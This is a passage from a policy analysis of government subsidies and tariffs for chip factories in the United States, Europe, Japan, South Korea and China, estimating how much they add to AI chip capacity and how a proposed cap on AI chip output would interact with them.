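Calling the credit a "data centre subsidy" is partly right. The money goes to factories, and data centre owners benefit only if it makes chips cheaper or more plentiful. How much of the benefit reaches AI depends on the fab. Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI takes just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026, so the label is a fair description of the credit for a new leading-edge logic fab but a poor one for a fab that makes chips for cars.

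Letting the credit expire would also be a slow and imprecise way to limit AI chips. Companies would keep the credit for fabs they had already begun, so expiry would mainly affect fabs that might open around 2030 or later. The deadline gives companies a reason to start construction early. Expiry would also remove support from fabs that make older types of chips, which advocates of a cap mostly don't object to.

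In October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to extend the CHIPS Act tax credit to builders of AI data centres, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI calls for CHIPS Act tax credit to be extended* (2025) reported. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Tax Subsidy Efforts Amount to Silicon Valley Socialism* (2025), an opinion piece, objected that taxpayers would then be supporting everything from data centres to steel parts for the electricity grid. The extended credit would also be much harder to reconcile with a cap on AI chip output, because a fab can switch to phone processors if the government limits AI chips, but an AI data centre is of little use without them.

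A proposal with wider support would extend the semiconductor tax credit to chip design. The Semiconductor Industry Association announced in *Top Business Groups Urge Congress to Extend, Expand Successful Semiconductor Tax Credit* (May 2026) that 18 business groups wanted this change. Unless Congress excluded AI chips, companies such as Nvidia could then claim the credit for designing faster ones, and MIRI's Article VIII would restrict that work. Separate bills would extend the credit to materials used in chipmaking and to making semiconductors in space.

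### Tariffs as pressure to build

In March 2025 Trump told Congress to "get rid of" the CHIPS Act and argued that tariffs were a better way than grants to make companies build in the United States. Later that year he nevertheless signed the law that raised the tax credit to 35%.

The legal basis for the chip tariff is Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. Trump imposed a 25% tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips in the White House proclamation *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (14 January 2026). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* (2026) gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of these chips.

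Most American buyers do not have to pay the import duty. The proclamation exempts chips for data centres in the United States, research, startups, repairs, public agencies, and most consumer and industrial uses. The duty applies mainly to chips that pass through the country on their way to buyers elsewhere. Importers can often reclaim a duty when they re-export goods, but the proclamation does not allow this.

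The exemption for data centres greatly reduces what importers pay. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, found that the United States imported $143.2 billion of computer processing units in the first half of 2026 with hardly any of this tariff paid. The full 25% would have come to about $36 billion. The current tariff therefore gives companies that supply American data centres almost no reason to move their production.

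The pressure to invest comes from a possible second phase described in the proclamation, with "significant" tariffs on a wider range of chips and lower rates for companies that invest in American production. The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026) reported on 2 September that Lutnick had said companies that produce in the United States would pay no duty, and those that do not build there should expect tariffs. South Korea, Taiwan and Japan have already reached framework agreements that could reduce their exposure to tariffs in return for large investments, according to JD Supra's *Presidential Action on Semiconductors and Critical Minerals Under Section 232*.

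At the end of August, officials were still discussing tariffs on servers and laptops as well as chips, and exemptions based on how much a foreign company invested in American chipmaking. They had not settled the rates, 정 (2026) reported in *美, 반도체·서버·노트북에 추가 관세 검토*. Lutnick was due to review the market for data centre chips by 1 July, which could lead Trump to end the exemption. Stan (2026) found in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* that the government had not published the review by 27 August and that the exemption still stood.

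Applying semiconductor tariffs to data centres would raise the cost of AI in the United States. CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor Tariffs to Data Centers Would Cost the U.S. $90 Billion* (2026) estimates that a 25% tariff would amount to a 15.6% tax on building data centres, and that companies would relocate, cancel or delay about a fifth of the construction they plan for 2026–2030. CCIA is a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, so it has an interest in a high estimate. The one-fifth figure also combines projects companies would drop with projects they would move abroad. Only the dropped projects would reduce world demand for AI chips, and a tariff would not limit how many chips American fabs make.

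For chipmakers, the threat of tariffs works much like a subsidy, except that importers and their customers bear the cost. Gelsinger argues that tariffs and the tax credit complement each other, because tariffs give companies a reason to build in the United States and the credit makes it affordable. If the tariff exemptions depend on investment, a foreign chipmaker could have a reason to build an American fab even if it expected a cap on AI chip output to keep part of the fab idle, because the fab would let it import its other chips more cheaply.

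## How Europe, Japan, South Korea and China pay for new chip factories

Governments in Europe, Japan, South Korea and China also pay for chip factories, but only some of the money goes to AI chips. European governments mostly subsidise fabs that supply carmakers and industrial companies. Japan is trying to rebuild advanced logic chip manufacturing almost from scratch, South Korea supports the two companies that make most high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and China funds nearly every stage of chip production. A cap on AI chips would therefore disrupt some of these programmes much more than others.

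### The European Union's first Chips Act

The EU has little chip money of its own. Its chip package, which includes the Chips Act that took effect in September 2023, was supposed to mobilise at least €86 billion by 2030, half of it private. According to the European Court of Auditors' *The EU's strategy for microchips* (2025), the European Commission is responsible for only about €4.5 billion of this. EU treaties restrict subsidies by member states, so a government that wants to support a fab needs the Commission's approval. In 2022 the Commission explained when it would approve aid for "first-of-a-kind" fabs, which bring a process or product that Europe lacks.

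Germany is providing €5 billion to ESMC, a joint venture in Dresden between TSMC, Bosch, Infineon and NXP. This is the largest award for a single fab in operation or under construction. The fab will use 28/22 and 16/12 nanometre processes, mainly for cars and industrial equipment, and should produce 480,000 wafers a year when it reaches full capacity in 2029 (European Commission, *Commission approves €5 billion German State aid measure to support ESMC*, 2024). At a topping-out ceremony in September 2026, ESMC's president said that the project was on schedule and within budget (Focus Taiwan, *Construction of TSMC fab in Germany on track*, 2026). Production should begin at the end of 2027 (廖, *台積電ESMC估2027年底生產*, 2026).

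Other European awards follow the same pattern. Infineon opened a €5 billion fab for power and analogue chips in Dresden in July 2026, according to Evertiq's *Infineon opens €5 billion Smart Power Fab in Dresden* (2026). Silicon UK's *EU Approves Germany’s €920m Aid For Infineon Plant* also lists €2.9 billion of French aid for a fab that STMicroelectronics and GlobalFoundries planned in Crolles. Germany has since promised €495 million to GlobalFoundries in Dresden and €128 million to X-FAB in Erfurt, according to Evertiq's *EU approves €623 million German aid for two chip fabs* (2025). In July 2026 the EU approved aid for four more German projects, as reported in Reuters' *EU approves €659 million in German aid for four chip plants*.

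The main exception is the €1.3 billion that Italy offered Silicon Box, a Singaporean company, for a packaging plant in Novara. The plant would make no wafers but could still contribute to AI chip output. The auditors counted €10.2 billion of aid in the Commission's first four approvals. The later awards named here bring the total to about €13.7 billion, roughly a tenth of which is for Silicon Box.

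The Commission can approve only enough aid to fill a project's funding gap, which is the minimum the company needs in order to invest. The American tax credit, by contrast, pays the same percentage whether or not a company needs it. If a fab's owner expected a cap on AI chip output to reduce its profits, the funding gap would be larger, and a government could justify more aid for the same fab. A cap would make little difference to ESMC's gap, since few of its customers want AI chips.

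Some chipmakers have also accepted public control over what their fabs make in return for European aid. In a declared supply crisis, the Commission may require certain subsidised fabs to prioritise orders for critical sectors, and ESMC has agreed to this. The power takes effect only in 2028, and the auditors doubt how well it will work, because a production line needs time to qualify for a different chip. It also differs from a cap in that it lets officials demand more of a product in an emergency, while a cap would have to forbid a product for years.

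### Europe's 20% target

The Act aimed for the EU to make 20% of the world's cutting-edge and sustainable chips by value in 2030. The auditors called this target overly ambitious and concluded that the Act was very unlikely to achieve it. To reach it, Europe would have had to roughly quadruple its capacity. In 2024 the Commission itself forecast a share of 11.7%, up from 9.8% in 2022, according to the European Court of Auditors' *Key facts and findings* (2025).

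An earlier strategy from 2013 had failed in much the same way. European capacity grew by 63% between 2012 and 2022, but capacity elsewhere grew faster, so Europe's share fell. The auditors criticised the Commission for preparing the Chips Act without fully examining why the earlier strategy had failed.

"Cutting-edge" in the target meant below 5 nanometres, which includes the processes used for the newest AI chips. The auditors found 13 first-of-a-kind projects, approved or planned, of which only two were at this level. The chipmaker had put both on hold. Intel has since scrapped its planned €30 billion factory in Magdeburg, Science|Business reported. Europe's effort has therefore added no leading-edge capacity so far, and Intel's withdrawal shows that a government has little control over such a programme even when it offers a large subsidy.

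The Commission also measured its starting point badly. The 10% share it hoped to double was based on the revenue of companies headquartered in the EU, across the whole chip supply chain. The EU's share of cutting-edge production in 2020 was zero, because no fab there could make chips below 22 nanometres. When share is measured by company headquarters, a European designer that has its chips made in Taiwan raises Europe's share, while a fab in Dresden owned mostly by TSMC may raise it very little. The target is therefore a poor guide to how much chipmaking capacity inspectors would have to watch in Europe under a cap.

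Pierre Chastanet, who heads the Commission's microelectronics unit, told a conference in June 2026 that keeping Europe's share steady was an achievement, because other countries had increased their investment enormously and the world market had doubled. This is a fair defence of the spending but not of the target, since the Commission knew in 2022 that other governments were subsidising chips too.

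The target also did not match what European manufacturers were short of. During the pandemic, carmakers lacked older chips, and European companies surveyed in 2022 expected most of their demand to be for chips of 65–90 nanometres. This evidence suggests that the fabs for older chips that Europe subsidised were a sensible choice. They would also fit easily with a cap on AI chips.

European public money may have done more for AI chips through research than through factories. The auditors examined two completed EU projects on cutting-edge chipmaking and found that companies use the resulting equipment mainly outside the EU. The Chips Act continues this support with €1.86 billion of EU money for pilot lines, where companies can test new processes before mass production. One, at the Belgian research centre imec, is for processes beyond 2 nanometres. MIRI's Article VIII could stop the work at imec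 without affecting the Dresden fabs.

### Chips Act 2.0

On 3 June 2026 the European Commission proposed to replace the Chips Act. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) reports that over €52 billion of public and private investment was committed under the first Act, but that Europe still depends almost entirely on the United States and Asia for chips below 5 nanometres, including AI chips. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Chips act 2.0* (2026), the first Act focused too much on building very large factories and too little on design, packaging, materials and demand.

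Van Gerven (2026), in *EU Chips Act 2.0 draft drops front-end manufacturing priority*, observed that the new proposal would widen support so that makers of equipment and specialty materials could also qualify for aid, along with wafer fabs. But the Commission gives its highest priority to one factory, which would be the first in the EU to combine leading-edge manufacturing with advanced 3D packaging. It would make AI chips and other semiconductors, and pilot production could start between 2030 and 2033. Chastanet said that data centres need processors, AI accelerators and memory, that Europe has very limited capacity in all three, and that "those are the areas where we want to invest".

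If this factory were built, European policy would conflict with a cap much more than it does now. The plan also depends on finding customers. The Commission found that without reliable demand, new European capacity "risks being underutilised", and the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Review of the European Chips Act (Chips Act 2.0)* (2026) lists weak demand for advanced European chips among the problems the Commission wants to solve. Partly to address this, the Commission has separately proposed tripling the EU's data centre capacity, but a cap on AI chips would reduce the demand it is trying to create.

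France's support matters, and Amandine Reix, an official at its economy ministry, welcomed the proposal in general but wanted evidence of European demand for the advanced foundry. Even without any worry about AI, Europe could end up without a leading-edge AI chip fab because nobody is confident it would get enough orders.

The factory also has no budget. Van Gerven reported that the Commission hopes for €120 billion of public and private investment in the whole industry, but cannot request most of its own share until governments agree on the EU budget for 2028–2034. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2026) has asked for at least €20 billion. Frank Bösenberg, who runs an association of chip companies in Saxony, called the proposal "more a wish list than a real industrial policy" for now. The Commission's internal review board rejected the first version of the impact assessment in January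 2026 and accepted a second in March, but still thought the Commission had not properly analysed the risk of spending the money inefficiently.

Support for design is further along. In November 2026 the EU began a €525 million initiative for start-ups in chip design, where European firms earn less than 1% of world revenue (Euronews, *Europe is betting €525 million on chip design start-ups*, 2026). A start-up that designed an AI chip would probably have TSMC make it. The start-up would compete for existing capacity without adding any, so a cap would affect its sales but would not leave a European fab idle.

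The European Parliament and the member states still have to approve Chips Act 2.0. In June, Chastanet expected negotiations to take 12 to 18 months. On 4 December 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, was still urging them to agree quickly, according to the European Commission's report of a meeting in Helsinki (2026).

### Japan

Japan gives large grants to a few companies. Japanese firms' share of world chip sales fell from about half in 1988 to about a tenth in 2019, by the industry ministry's count, and the country had stopped competing in advanced logic chips. The ministry wants annual sales of chips made in Japan to reach ¥15 trillion by 2030, about three times the 2020 level. In November 2024 the government announced at least ¥10 trillion (about $67 billion at ¥150 to the dollar) of support for chips and AI by fiscal year 2030. The total includes loans,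 guarantees and investments as well as grants.

A company that takes a grant for an advanced fab must normally keep producing there for at least ten years and raise output when supplies are short. If AI chip output were capped, the company could still meet the ten-year condition by making other chips. But Krueger's plan would require closing the fab, and the condition would make that harder.

TSMC's two fabs in Kumamoto show how quickly support for mature chips can lead to support for advanced ones. The Japanese government offered up to ¥476 billion for the first fab, which began volume production at the end of 2024. It uses 28/22- and 16/12-nanometre processes, much like the Dresden fab, and makes chips for customers such as Sony and the car parts maker Denso. The second fab was to receive up to ¥732 billion and use 6- and 7-nanometre processes. In February 2026, with construction under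 way, TSMC said it intended to use the 3-nanometre process there instead, as the newest AI chips do.

Rapidus is a much riskier project. Eight Japanese companies, including Toyota, Sony and SoftBank, founded it in 2022 to make 2-nanometre chips in Hokkaido using technology from IBM. They contributed only ¥7.3 billion at the start, and the state has paid for most of the rest. By fiscal 2025 the government had committed about ¥1.7 trillion, and at the end of that year it planned to raise the total to about ¥2.9 trillion by fiscal 2027. Rapidus started its pilot line in April 2025, announced working transistors three months later, and planned mass production for 2027, about two years after TSMC began making 2-nanometre chips in volume.

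Rapidus has looked for customers among AI chip designers, such as Tenstorrent of the United States and Preferred Networks of Japan, and has no established business in phone processors. TSMC could survive a cap on AI chip output by supplying more wafers to Apple, but the same cap might leave Rapidus with very few customers. The Japanese state, as its main backer, would bear most of the loss. On the other hand, keeping a new foundry out of AI chips would cost relatively little while it has little to sell.

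The third large recipient is Micron, which makes DRAM in Hiroshima. DRAM is the memory used in ordinary computers and in HBM stacks. Japan offered Micron up to ¥192 billion in 2023 and up to ¥500 billion more in 2025, when Micron planned to spend about ¥1.5 trillion on new capacity in Hiroshima. Micron plans to use much of this capacity for HBM and to begin shipments in about 2028.

The planned money for Rapidus and the maximum awards for Kumamoto and Hiroshima add up to about ¥4.8 trillion. Roughly three-quarters is for advanced logic, 14% for memory and 10% for the mature-node fab. Japan has also supported flash memory and power chips, so advanced logic's share of the whole programme is a little lower. Japan is still putting a much larger share of its chip subsidies into leading-edge logic than Europe is.

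### South Korea

South Korea has less need to attract chipmakers, because Samsung and SK Hynix already make most of the world's HBM. The government wants to keep that lead and catch up in logic chips, where Samsung is a distant second to TSMC. In January 2024 it set a goal of raising the country's share of the world market for non-memory chips from about 3% to 10% by 2030. It also backed a plan for the companies to invest ₩622 trillion, almost all of it private money, in a group of fabs south of Seoul by 2047.

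South Korea's main subsidy is a tax credit. Since 2025 a large company has been able to deduct 20% of what it invests in chip facilities from its tax. The rate was 15% from 2023 and 8% before that. SK Hynix estimated that M15X, a fab in Cheongju that it built mainly for HBM, would cost more than ₩20 trillion in the long run. If ₩20 trillion of that qualified, the credit would be worth ₩4 trillion, or nearly $3 billion at ₩1,400 to the dollar.

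Under South Korea's 2025 rules, a company that owes too little tax to use its full credit must carry the unused part forward to later years, whereas companies can receive the American credit as a payment. A cap on AI chip output that sharply reduced Samsung's or SK Hynix's profits would therefore also delay their subsidies. This gives the companies less reason than a payment would to build fabs they expect to leave idle.

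The government also lends to chipmakers through state banks and helps pay for power lines, water and roads. It enlarged its support package to ₩33 trillion in April 2025. At the end of that year it launched a ₩150 trillion fund for strategic industries. It plans to raise the money over five years, about half from government-backed bonds and the rest from private investors. The initial plan assigned about ₩21 trillion to semiconductors. Most of this is lent or invested, so companies must repay it or share their profits, which makes it worth much less to them than a grant of the same size.

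In January 2026 South Korea's National Assembly passed a special law for the chip industry. It creates a committee under the president and a special budget account that runs until 2036, and gives the government a clearer legal basis for supporting infrastructure. The Assembly left out the exemption from the 52-hour working week limit that chip companies had wanted for their researchers. The law does not limit what subsidised fabs make.

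Construction has been rapid. SK Hynix opened the cleanroom of its M15X fab in October 2025 and planned to open the first of four much larger fabs in Yongin in 2027. Samsung decided in November 2025 to resume building a fifth fab in Pyeongtaek and planned to start operating it in 2028. This construction may depend little on public money. In May 2026 Bits&Chips, the magazine where van Gerven is an editor, reported that large technology companies had offered to finance an expansion by SK Hynix. A tax credit probably adds little capacity when customers are willing to pay for a fab in advance.

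South Korean support is the most important of the four for AI chips at present, because high-bandwidth memory (HBM) has been one of the main limits on their output. Under a cap on AI chips, the memory fabs could use the same wafers to make ordinary DRAM for phones and computers, though they would have little use for the equipment that stacks and connects HBM dies. HBM needs about three times as many wafers per bit as ordinary DRAM, so the switch could considerably increase the supply of memory. That could lower memory prices for consumers, but Korean chipmakers would lose their most profitable product.

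### China

China uses the widest range of instruments, and outsiders know least about how much it spends. The best-known part is the national chip fund, a state investment company that buys shares in chipmakers and their suppliers. Its first round, in 2014, raised about 139 billion yuan, and the second, in 2019, about 204 billion. The third, in 2024, raised 344 billion yuan, or about $47.5 billion, from the finance ministry, state banks and other state investors. According to 박, Gelsinger has pointed out that the third round is larger than the $39 billion of manufacturing grants in the American CHIPS Act.

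Gelsinger's comparison is correct but somewhat misleading. The Chinese fund invests over many years and aims to earn its money back, while an American company keeps its grant. The comparison also leaves out the American tax credit and China's other spending. An often-quoted estimate from the American chip industry puts total Chinese government support at more than $150 billion for 2014–2030, but it is several years old, and the industry was asking Congress for subsidies at the time.

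In China, tax relief depends on how advanced a fab is. Under rules from 2020, a fab that works at 28 nanometres or below and will operate for more than 15 years pays no corporate income tax for ten years, counted from its first profitable year. Fabs at 65 nanometres or below pay none for five years and half the normal rate for another five. Fabs using older technology get less. The top category covers fabs that make 28-nanometre chips for washing machines as well as those that make China's most advanced processors.

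Local governments in China also provide land and cheap loans, and buy shares in individual fabs. Investment companies owned by Beijing and Shenzhen have put money into fabs of SMIC, the country's largest foundry, and the city of Hefei helped to start CXMT, its largest DRAM maker. Some locally funded companies have failed, including HSMC in Wuhan, which promised 14- and 7-nanometre chips but collapsed without making any. Because several provinces often want the same industry, local support can create more capacity than national planners intended.

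China's stated aim is self-sufficiency, which US export controls have made more urgent. Its 2015 industrial plan led to a widely cited target of meeting 70% of the country's chip demand from domestic production by 2025. The research firm TechInsights estimated the figure at about 23% in 2023, including production at foreign companies' fabs in China. China missed the target by a long way, but it built a great deal of capacity. A forecast by the consultancy BCG and the Semiconductor Industry Association, cited in the European Court of Auditors' report, puts China's share of world capacity at 22% in 2030, up from 11% in 2010.

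Most of this capacity is for mature chips. The auditors noted that over 30% of the EU's imports of such chips already come from China. SMIC has made 7-nanometre chips, including Huawei's AI processors, without extreme ultraviolet machines since about 2022. It makes them at higher cost and in much smaller numbers than TSMC could. CXMT has been developing HBM to replace the imports that American controls have blocked. In May 2026, according to Bits&Chips, Huawei claimed to have found a way to make 1.4-nanometre-class chips without the most advanced printing machines. Huawei would have to make such chips in volume for the claim to be good evidence of China's capacity.

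A cap would affect China and Europe differently because their advanced chip programmes serve different purposes. Europe could give up its planned AI chip fab and keep nearly everything it has subsidised so far. China could keep its mature fabs, but would have to stop short of a goal that its leaders consider essential to national security. China's advanced lines are also harder for outsiders to count, because they belong to companies with close ties to the state and support comes from many levels of government.

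### How much of the money reaches AI chips

None of the four publishes a breakdown of its support by final use. The percentages below for the EU and Japan are rough estimates based on the awards already described, and the entries for South Korea and China are judgements based on what their companies build. All four entries reflect what the money could help make, which may not end up being AI chips.

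| Programme | Leading-edge logic | HBM | Advanced packaging | Mature nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | None so far; Chips Act 2.0 proposes a fab with pilot production in 2030–2033 | None | About 10% of approved aid, for one plant in Italy | Most of the rest |
| Japan | About 75% of the largest awards, for Rapidus and TSMC's second Kumamoto fab | Up to 14%, for Micron, shared with ordinary DRAM | Small, mostly research | About 10%, for TSMC's first Kumamoto fab |
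| South Korea | A smaller part, through Samsung's foundry | Probably the largest contribution to AI chips, shared with ordinary DRAM | Some, mainly for stacking HBM | Probably little |
| China | A small but growing part, mostly at about 7 nanometres | Early development, mainly at CXMT | Some; amount unknown | Probably most new capacity |

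## How much capacity subsidies add, and when it opens

A subsidised fab increases the number of AI chips the world can make only if its owner would not have built the same capacity elsewhere without the subsidy. A company such as TSMC decides both how much leading-edge capacity to build and where to build it. A grant for building in Arizona clearly affects the location, but it is harder to establish whether it also affects the total amount built.

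### Hiring before the CHIPS Act

Economists have studied jobs more closely than factories, because employment figures come out sooner. *Employment Impacts of the CHIPS Act* (Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen, 2025; also issued as a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, 2026) compares 149 American counties that already had chip plants with counties that had only other high-tech industries. It estimates that the Act created 15,000–16,000 chipmaking jobs nationwide, nearly all of them between June 2021, when the Senate passed a forerunner of the Act, and August 2022, when the Act became law. Officials did not announce the first final award until September 2024, so by this estimate companies hired years before they received any money.

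In a comment published with the paper, the economist Gabriel Chodorow-Reich doubted that the Act explained all of this hiring. The comparison counties had fewer than 3,000 chip workers between them, so adjusting for their trend left the estimate close to the unadjusted rise in the other counties. A worldwide chip shortage had also begun in early 2021. Chip employment in Germany rose from spring 2021 too, at least after he removed jumps caused by reclassifying plants.

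Chodorow-Reich suggested that both explanations might be right. The shortage may have forced companies to expand somewhere in the world, and the promise of subsidies may have led them to do so in the United States. In that case, the Act changed where capacity was built but added little to the total. During the discussion of the paper, John Sabelhaus asked whether there was evidence that the Act had reduced chip employment abroad. That would be a good test of whether the Act moved capacity or added it, but none of the published replies answered his question.

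American chip employment rose from about 185,000 before the Senate vote to just over 200,000, then fell to about 190,000 by early 2025, according to NBER's *Job Growth in Counties Targeted by the CHIPS and Science Act*. The fall coincided with layoffs at Intel. In Maricopa County, Arizona, where Intel and TSMC are both building, the Boston Fed's *Where the CHIPS Fall* found no measurable net change in chip manufacturing jobs, because existing plants cut jobs while new ones hired. Jobs are a poor measure of capacity, since a new fab can make more chips with fewer people. Still, the employment figures provide little evidence that the Act had produced a lasting expansion by early 2025.

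### Two fabs under the same programme

TSMC and Intel both received their final awards in November 2024, then changed their factory schedules in opposite directions. Three months later, Intel postponed the opening of its Ohio fab from 2026 to 2030, citing "broader market demand". In July 2025 it warned that it might cancel the project if it could not find more customers, though it was still building in June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. By December 2025, TSMC was reportedly bringing mass production at its second Arizona fab forward from 2028 to 2027, and an executive attributed this to "AI-related demand from our customers".

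Customers can explain why one fab slowed down and the other sped up, but the subsidies cannot, because both companies had a grant and could claim the same tax credit. Without the subsidies, though, Intel might have abandoned Ohio and TSMC might have stayed in Taiwan. TSMC's original agreement to come to Arizona depended on an implicit promise of federal money, according to Haldane in *TSMC's US plant the result of industrial policy meant to counter China*. A former director of the CHIPS programme, in an opinion piece reposted by the speakers' agency WWSG, credits the $6.6 billion grant with securing TSMC's commitment to three fabs. Neither claims that TSMC would have built fewer fabs worldwide without the subsidies.

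TSMC has kept expanding in Taiwan while building fabs in Arizona, although it might have grown faster in Taiwan without them. Revelio Labs' *Is the Chips Act Achieving Its Objectives?* (2025) found that Taiwan had a growing share of job postings among the CHIPS Act's main beneficiaries, partly because TSMC was adding production there for AI.

### Moving a fab or adding one

Economic models can estimate what would have happened without a subsidy, but the answer depends on which choices the model allows. In *Industrial Policy, Location Choice, and Firm Performance in High-Tech Manufacturing*, Zhuo and Tiew used data from 2004 to 2015 to model TSMC's choice between Taiwan and the United States for one large fab. The American site would have cost $1.2 billion more to build, which subsidies on the scale of the CHIPS Act could roughly have covered. It would also have reduced TSMC's profit by $1.6–1.8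 billion, mostly in later years, when the fab's process had matured and cheaper Asian fabs could compete with it. With a tariff, the American site would have been $5.9 billion more profitable than the Taiwanese one.

This model cannot show whether subsidies lead to more fabs, because TSMC builds one fab in every version of it. But it suggests that a grant alone is a weak reason to move a fab, and that the threat of tariffs may have done more to bring TSMC's later investments to Arizona.

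*Technology Rivalry and Resilience Under Trade Disruptions* (Miao 2024) models how companies choose both how much chipmaking capacity to build and where to build it. Only a few companies can make advanced chips, so they build less than they would with more competitors, and prices stay higher. A subsidy makes capacity cheaper, so companies build more in total and put more of it in the country that pays. As long as trade continues, buyers elsewhere benefit too. In the model, with a 20% risk of a trade disruption, a 25% American subsidy raises consumer welfare in other countries by 4.6%, although 70% of that gain comes from faster innovation.

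Miao's estimates are the best reason to think that subsidies add capacity, but they may not carry over well to AI chips. They are based on demand for phones, tablets and personal computers, and Zhuo and Tiew point out that companies in the model can adjust their capacity without friction.

How much capacity subsidies add also depends on building costs. Miao estimates that capacity costs only 7.5% more to build in the United States than in East Asia. If so, the current 35% tax credit would cut the cost of an American fab to about 70% of that of an unsubsidised Asian one, giving companies a strong reason to build more in total. If the American cost is much higher than Miao estimates, a larger part of the credit only makes up the difference.

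How much capacity a subsidy adds probably depends on who receives it. TSMC would have built leading-edge fabs somewhere without American help, so much of its Arizona capacity would probably have been built elsewhere. Rapidus would hardly exist without the Japanese state's support, and China's advanced lines replace chips that their customers have trouble importing. The Japanese and Chinese projects are therefore closer to pure additions, though a successful Rapidus might lead TSMC to build less.

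Economists have not yet measured what happens when several governments subsidise at once. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhasz and colleagues, 2026) leaves the dynamics of a "subsidy race" to future research, and Bown and Wang (2024) describe the whole industry as under-researched.

### The arithmetic of share targets

Governments often state their aims as a share of the world's chips, and a share can rise in two ways. Suppose a country wants to raise its share from *s*₀ to *s*₁ while other countries keep all the capacity they have. If the world starts with capacity *W*, the other countries own (1 − *s*₀)*W*. This must equal (1 − *s*₁) of the new total, *W*′. World capacity therefore has to grow by

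(*W*′ − *W*)/*W* = (*s*₁ − *s*₀)/(1 − *s*₁).

For a country to go from 0 to 20% of world chipmaking capacity, world capacity has to grow by 25%, because the new fabs also enlarge the total. If two countries each did this, they would hold 40% between them, and world capacity would have to grow by 67%, more than double the increase needed for one.

If a cap fixed the world's output of AI chips, a country could go from making none of them to making 20% only if the other countries together cut their output by a fifth. Most of that cut would come from Taiwan.

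This formula cannot be applied in the same way to the American and European targets, because they are measured differently. In February 2024 Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, set a goal of making about 20% of the world's leading-edge logic chips in the United States by 2030, starting from almost none. Meeting that goal would require about a quarter more leading-edge logic capacity worldwide if no other country cut back. The EU's 20% target is a share by value, so Europe could move toward it by making higher-priced chips on the same number of wafers.

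American subsidies could account for only a small part of the expected growth in fab capacity. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024) forecast that the American share of worldwide capacity would rise from 10% to 14% by 2032, but fall to 8% without government action. The difference between 8% and 14% amounts to at most 7% more capacity worldwide, assuming the subsidies don't reduce construction elsewhere. If companies would have built the same total in other places, the subsidies add nothing. The 7% figure leaves out the effect of any foreign subsidies that the American ones provoked.

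Demand accounts for far more of the new capacity than subsidies do. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *New Report Projects Positive Impact of CHIPS Act, but Challenges Remain* projects that American capacity will grow 203% by 2032, roughly tripling. If this raises the country's share of world capacity by only four percentage points, capacity outside the United States must also about double.

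The effect could be larger for advanced logic chips. BCG, the consultancy that worked on the forecast, expects the American share of capacity for chips newer than 10 nanometres to rise from nearly zero in 2022 to 28% in 2032. That would increase world capacity for these chips by up to 39%, if none of it would otherwise have been built in another country. The forecast may be too favourable to the United States, because it seems to assume that Samsung will not expand its advanced logic capacity in South Korea, as Tom's Hardware's *U.S. to triple overall chip production by 2032* points out.

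BCG also projects that the United States will attract 28% of the world's fab investment between 2024 and 2032, compared with 9% at the earlier pace. This share is sometimes used as the main measure of the Act's success, but it would rise whether subsidies added fabs or moved them from other countries. A 2020 study by Varas and colleagues, which Zhuo and Tiew cite, projected that $50 billion of subsidies could bring the United States 19 new fabs and an additional 24% of the capacity the world would need by 2030. The study seems to take the world's need as given, in which case all 19 fabs would otherwise have been built in other countries.

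### From announcement to production

A new fab takes two to four years to build, and sometimes longer, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS. Getting from announcement to production takes longer still, because the company also needs permits, workers, money and customers. The schedules below come mostly from the Congressional Research Service.

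| Fab | Announced | First production date | Revised date | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, first Arizona fab | May 2020 | 2024 | 2025 | Too few workers who could install the equipment |
| Samsung, Taylor, Texas | November 2021 | 2024 | 2025, as of December 2023 | Possibly slow federal funding |
| Intel, Ohio | January 2022 | 2026 | 2030 | Weak demand |
| TSMC, second Arizona fab | December 2022 | 2026 | 2028, then 2027 | Uncertain federal funding, then AI demand |

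TSMC's first Arizona fab took about five years, and Intel's Ohio fab will take about eight if it keeps to the new date. TSMC has moved up the schedule for its second fab, but production there is still due a year later than the company first planned.

The subsidies themselves seem to have caused some of the delay. When TSMC postponed its second fab in January 2024, it cited uncertainty about its CHIPS Act award as one reason. GlobalFoundries committed to a second fab in Malta, New York, in July 2021, but six months later local media reported that it was waiting for Congress to pass the Act before submitting construction plans. A company that expects a grant has a reason to wait until it knows the terms, so subsidies can initially slow construction.

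Other delays had little to do with money. Micron delayed the opening of its first fab in Clay, New York, from 2028 to the third quarter of 2030. County officials blamed shortages of labour and supplies, and the project also needed an environmental review because Micron proposed to fill in more than 200 acres of wetland. Amkor changed the site of its packaging plant in Arizona after residents objected, and delayed production from 2027 to 2028.

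After a fab opens, it also needs time to reach full output. ESMC's fab in Dresden, for instance, should take one to two years.

Because of these lead times, fabs will keep opening for years after a government stops subsidising new ones. If a company breaks ground this month to meet the deadline for the American tax credit, and construction takes two to four years, the fab will open between the end of 2028 and the end of 2030. If a cap took effect in 2028, such fabs would be nearly finished, and their owners would have spent most of the money without yet making any wafers.

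### Whether new fabs come too late

David Manheim, a researcher on AI policy and catastrophic risk, argued in 2025 that policy on chip factories matters much less to the future of AI than governments suppose. If AI advances very fast, he reasoned, the location of the important chips is already settled, because factory policies make a difference over the next decade and not before 2028. If AI advances slowly, he argued, it hardly matters who makes the chips, because sellers will find ways to supply whoever pays most, and the countries that use AI most widely will gain most from it.

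A specialist in chip export policy replied that the important dates might well fall between these two cases. From 2025 to 2035, a country with ten times its rival's computing power could run ten times as many AI agents, even if the two countries' models were equally good. If AI speeds up AI research, a lead of two or three years could be decisive.

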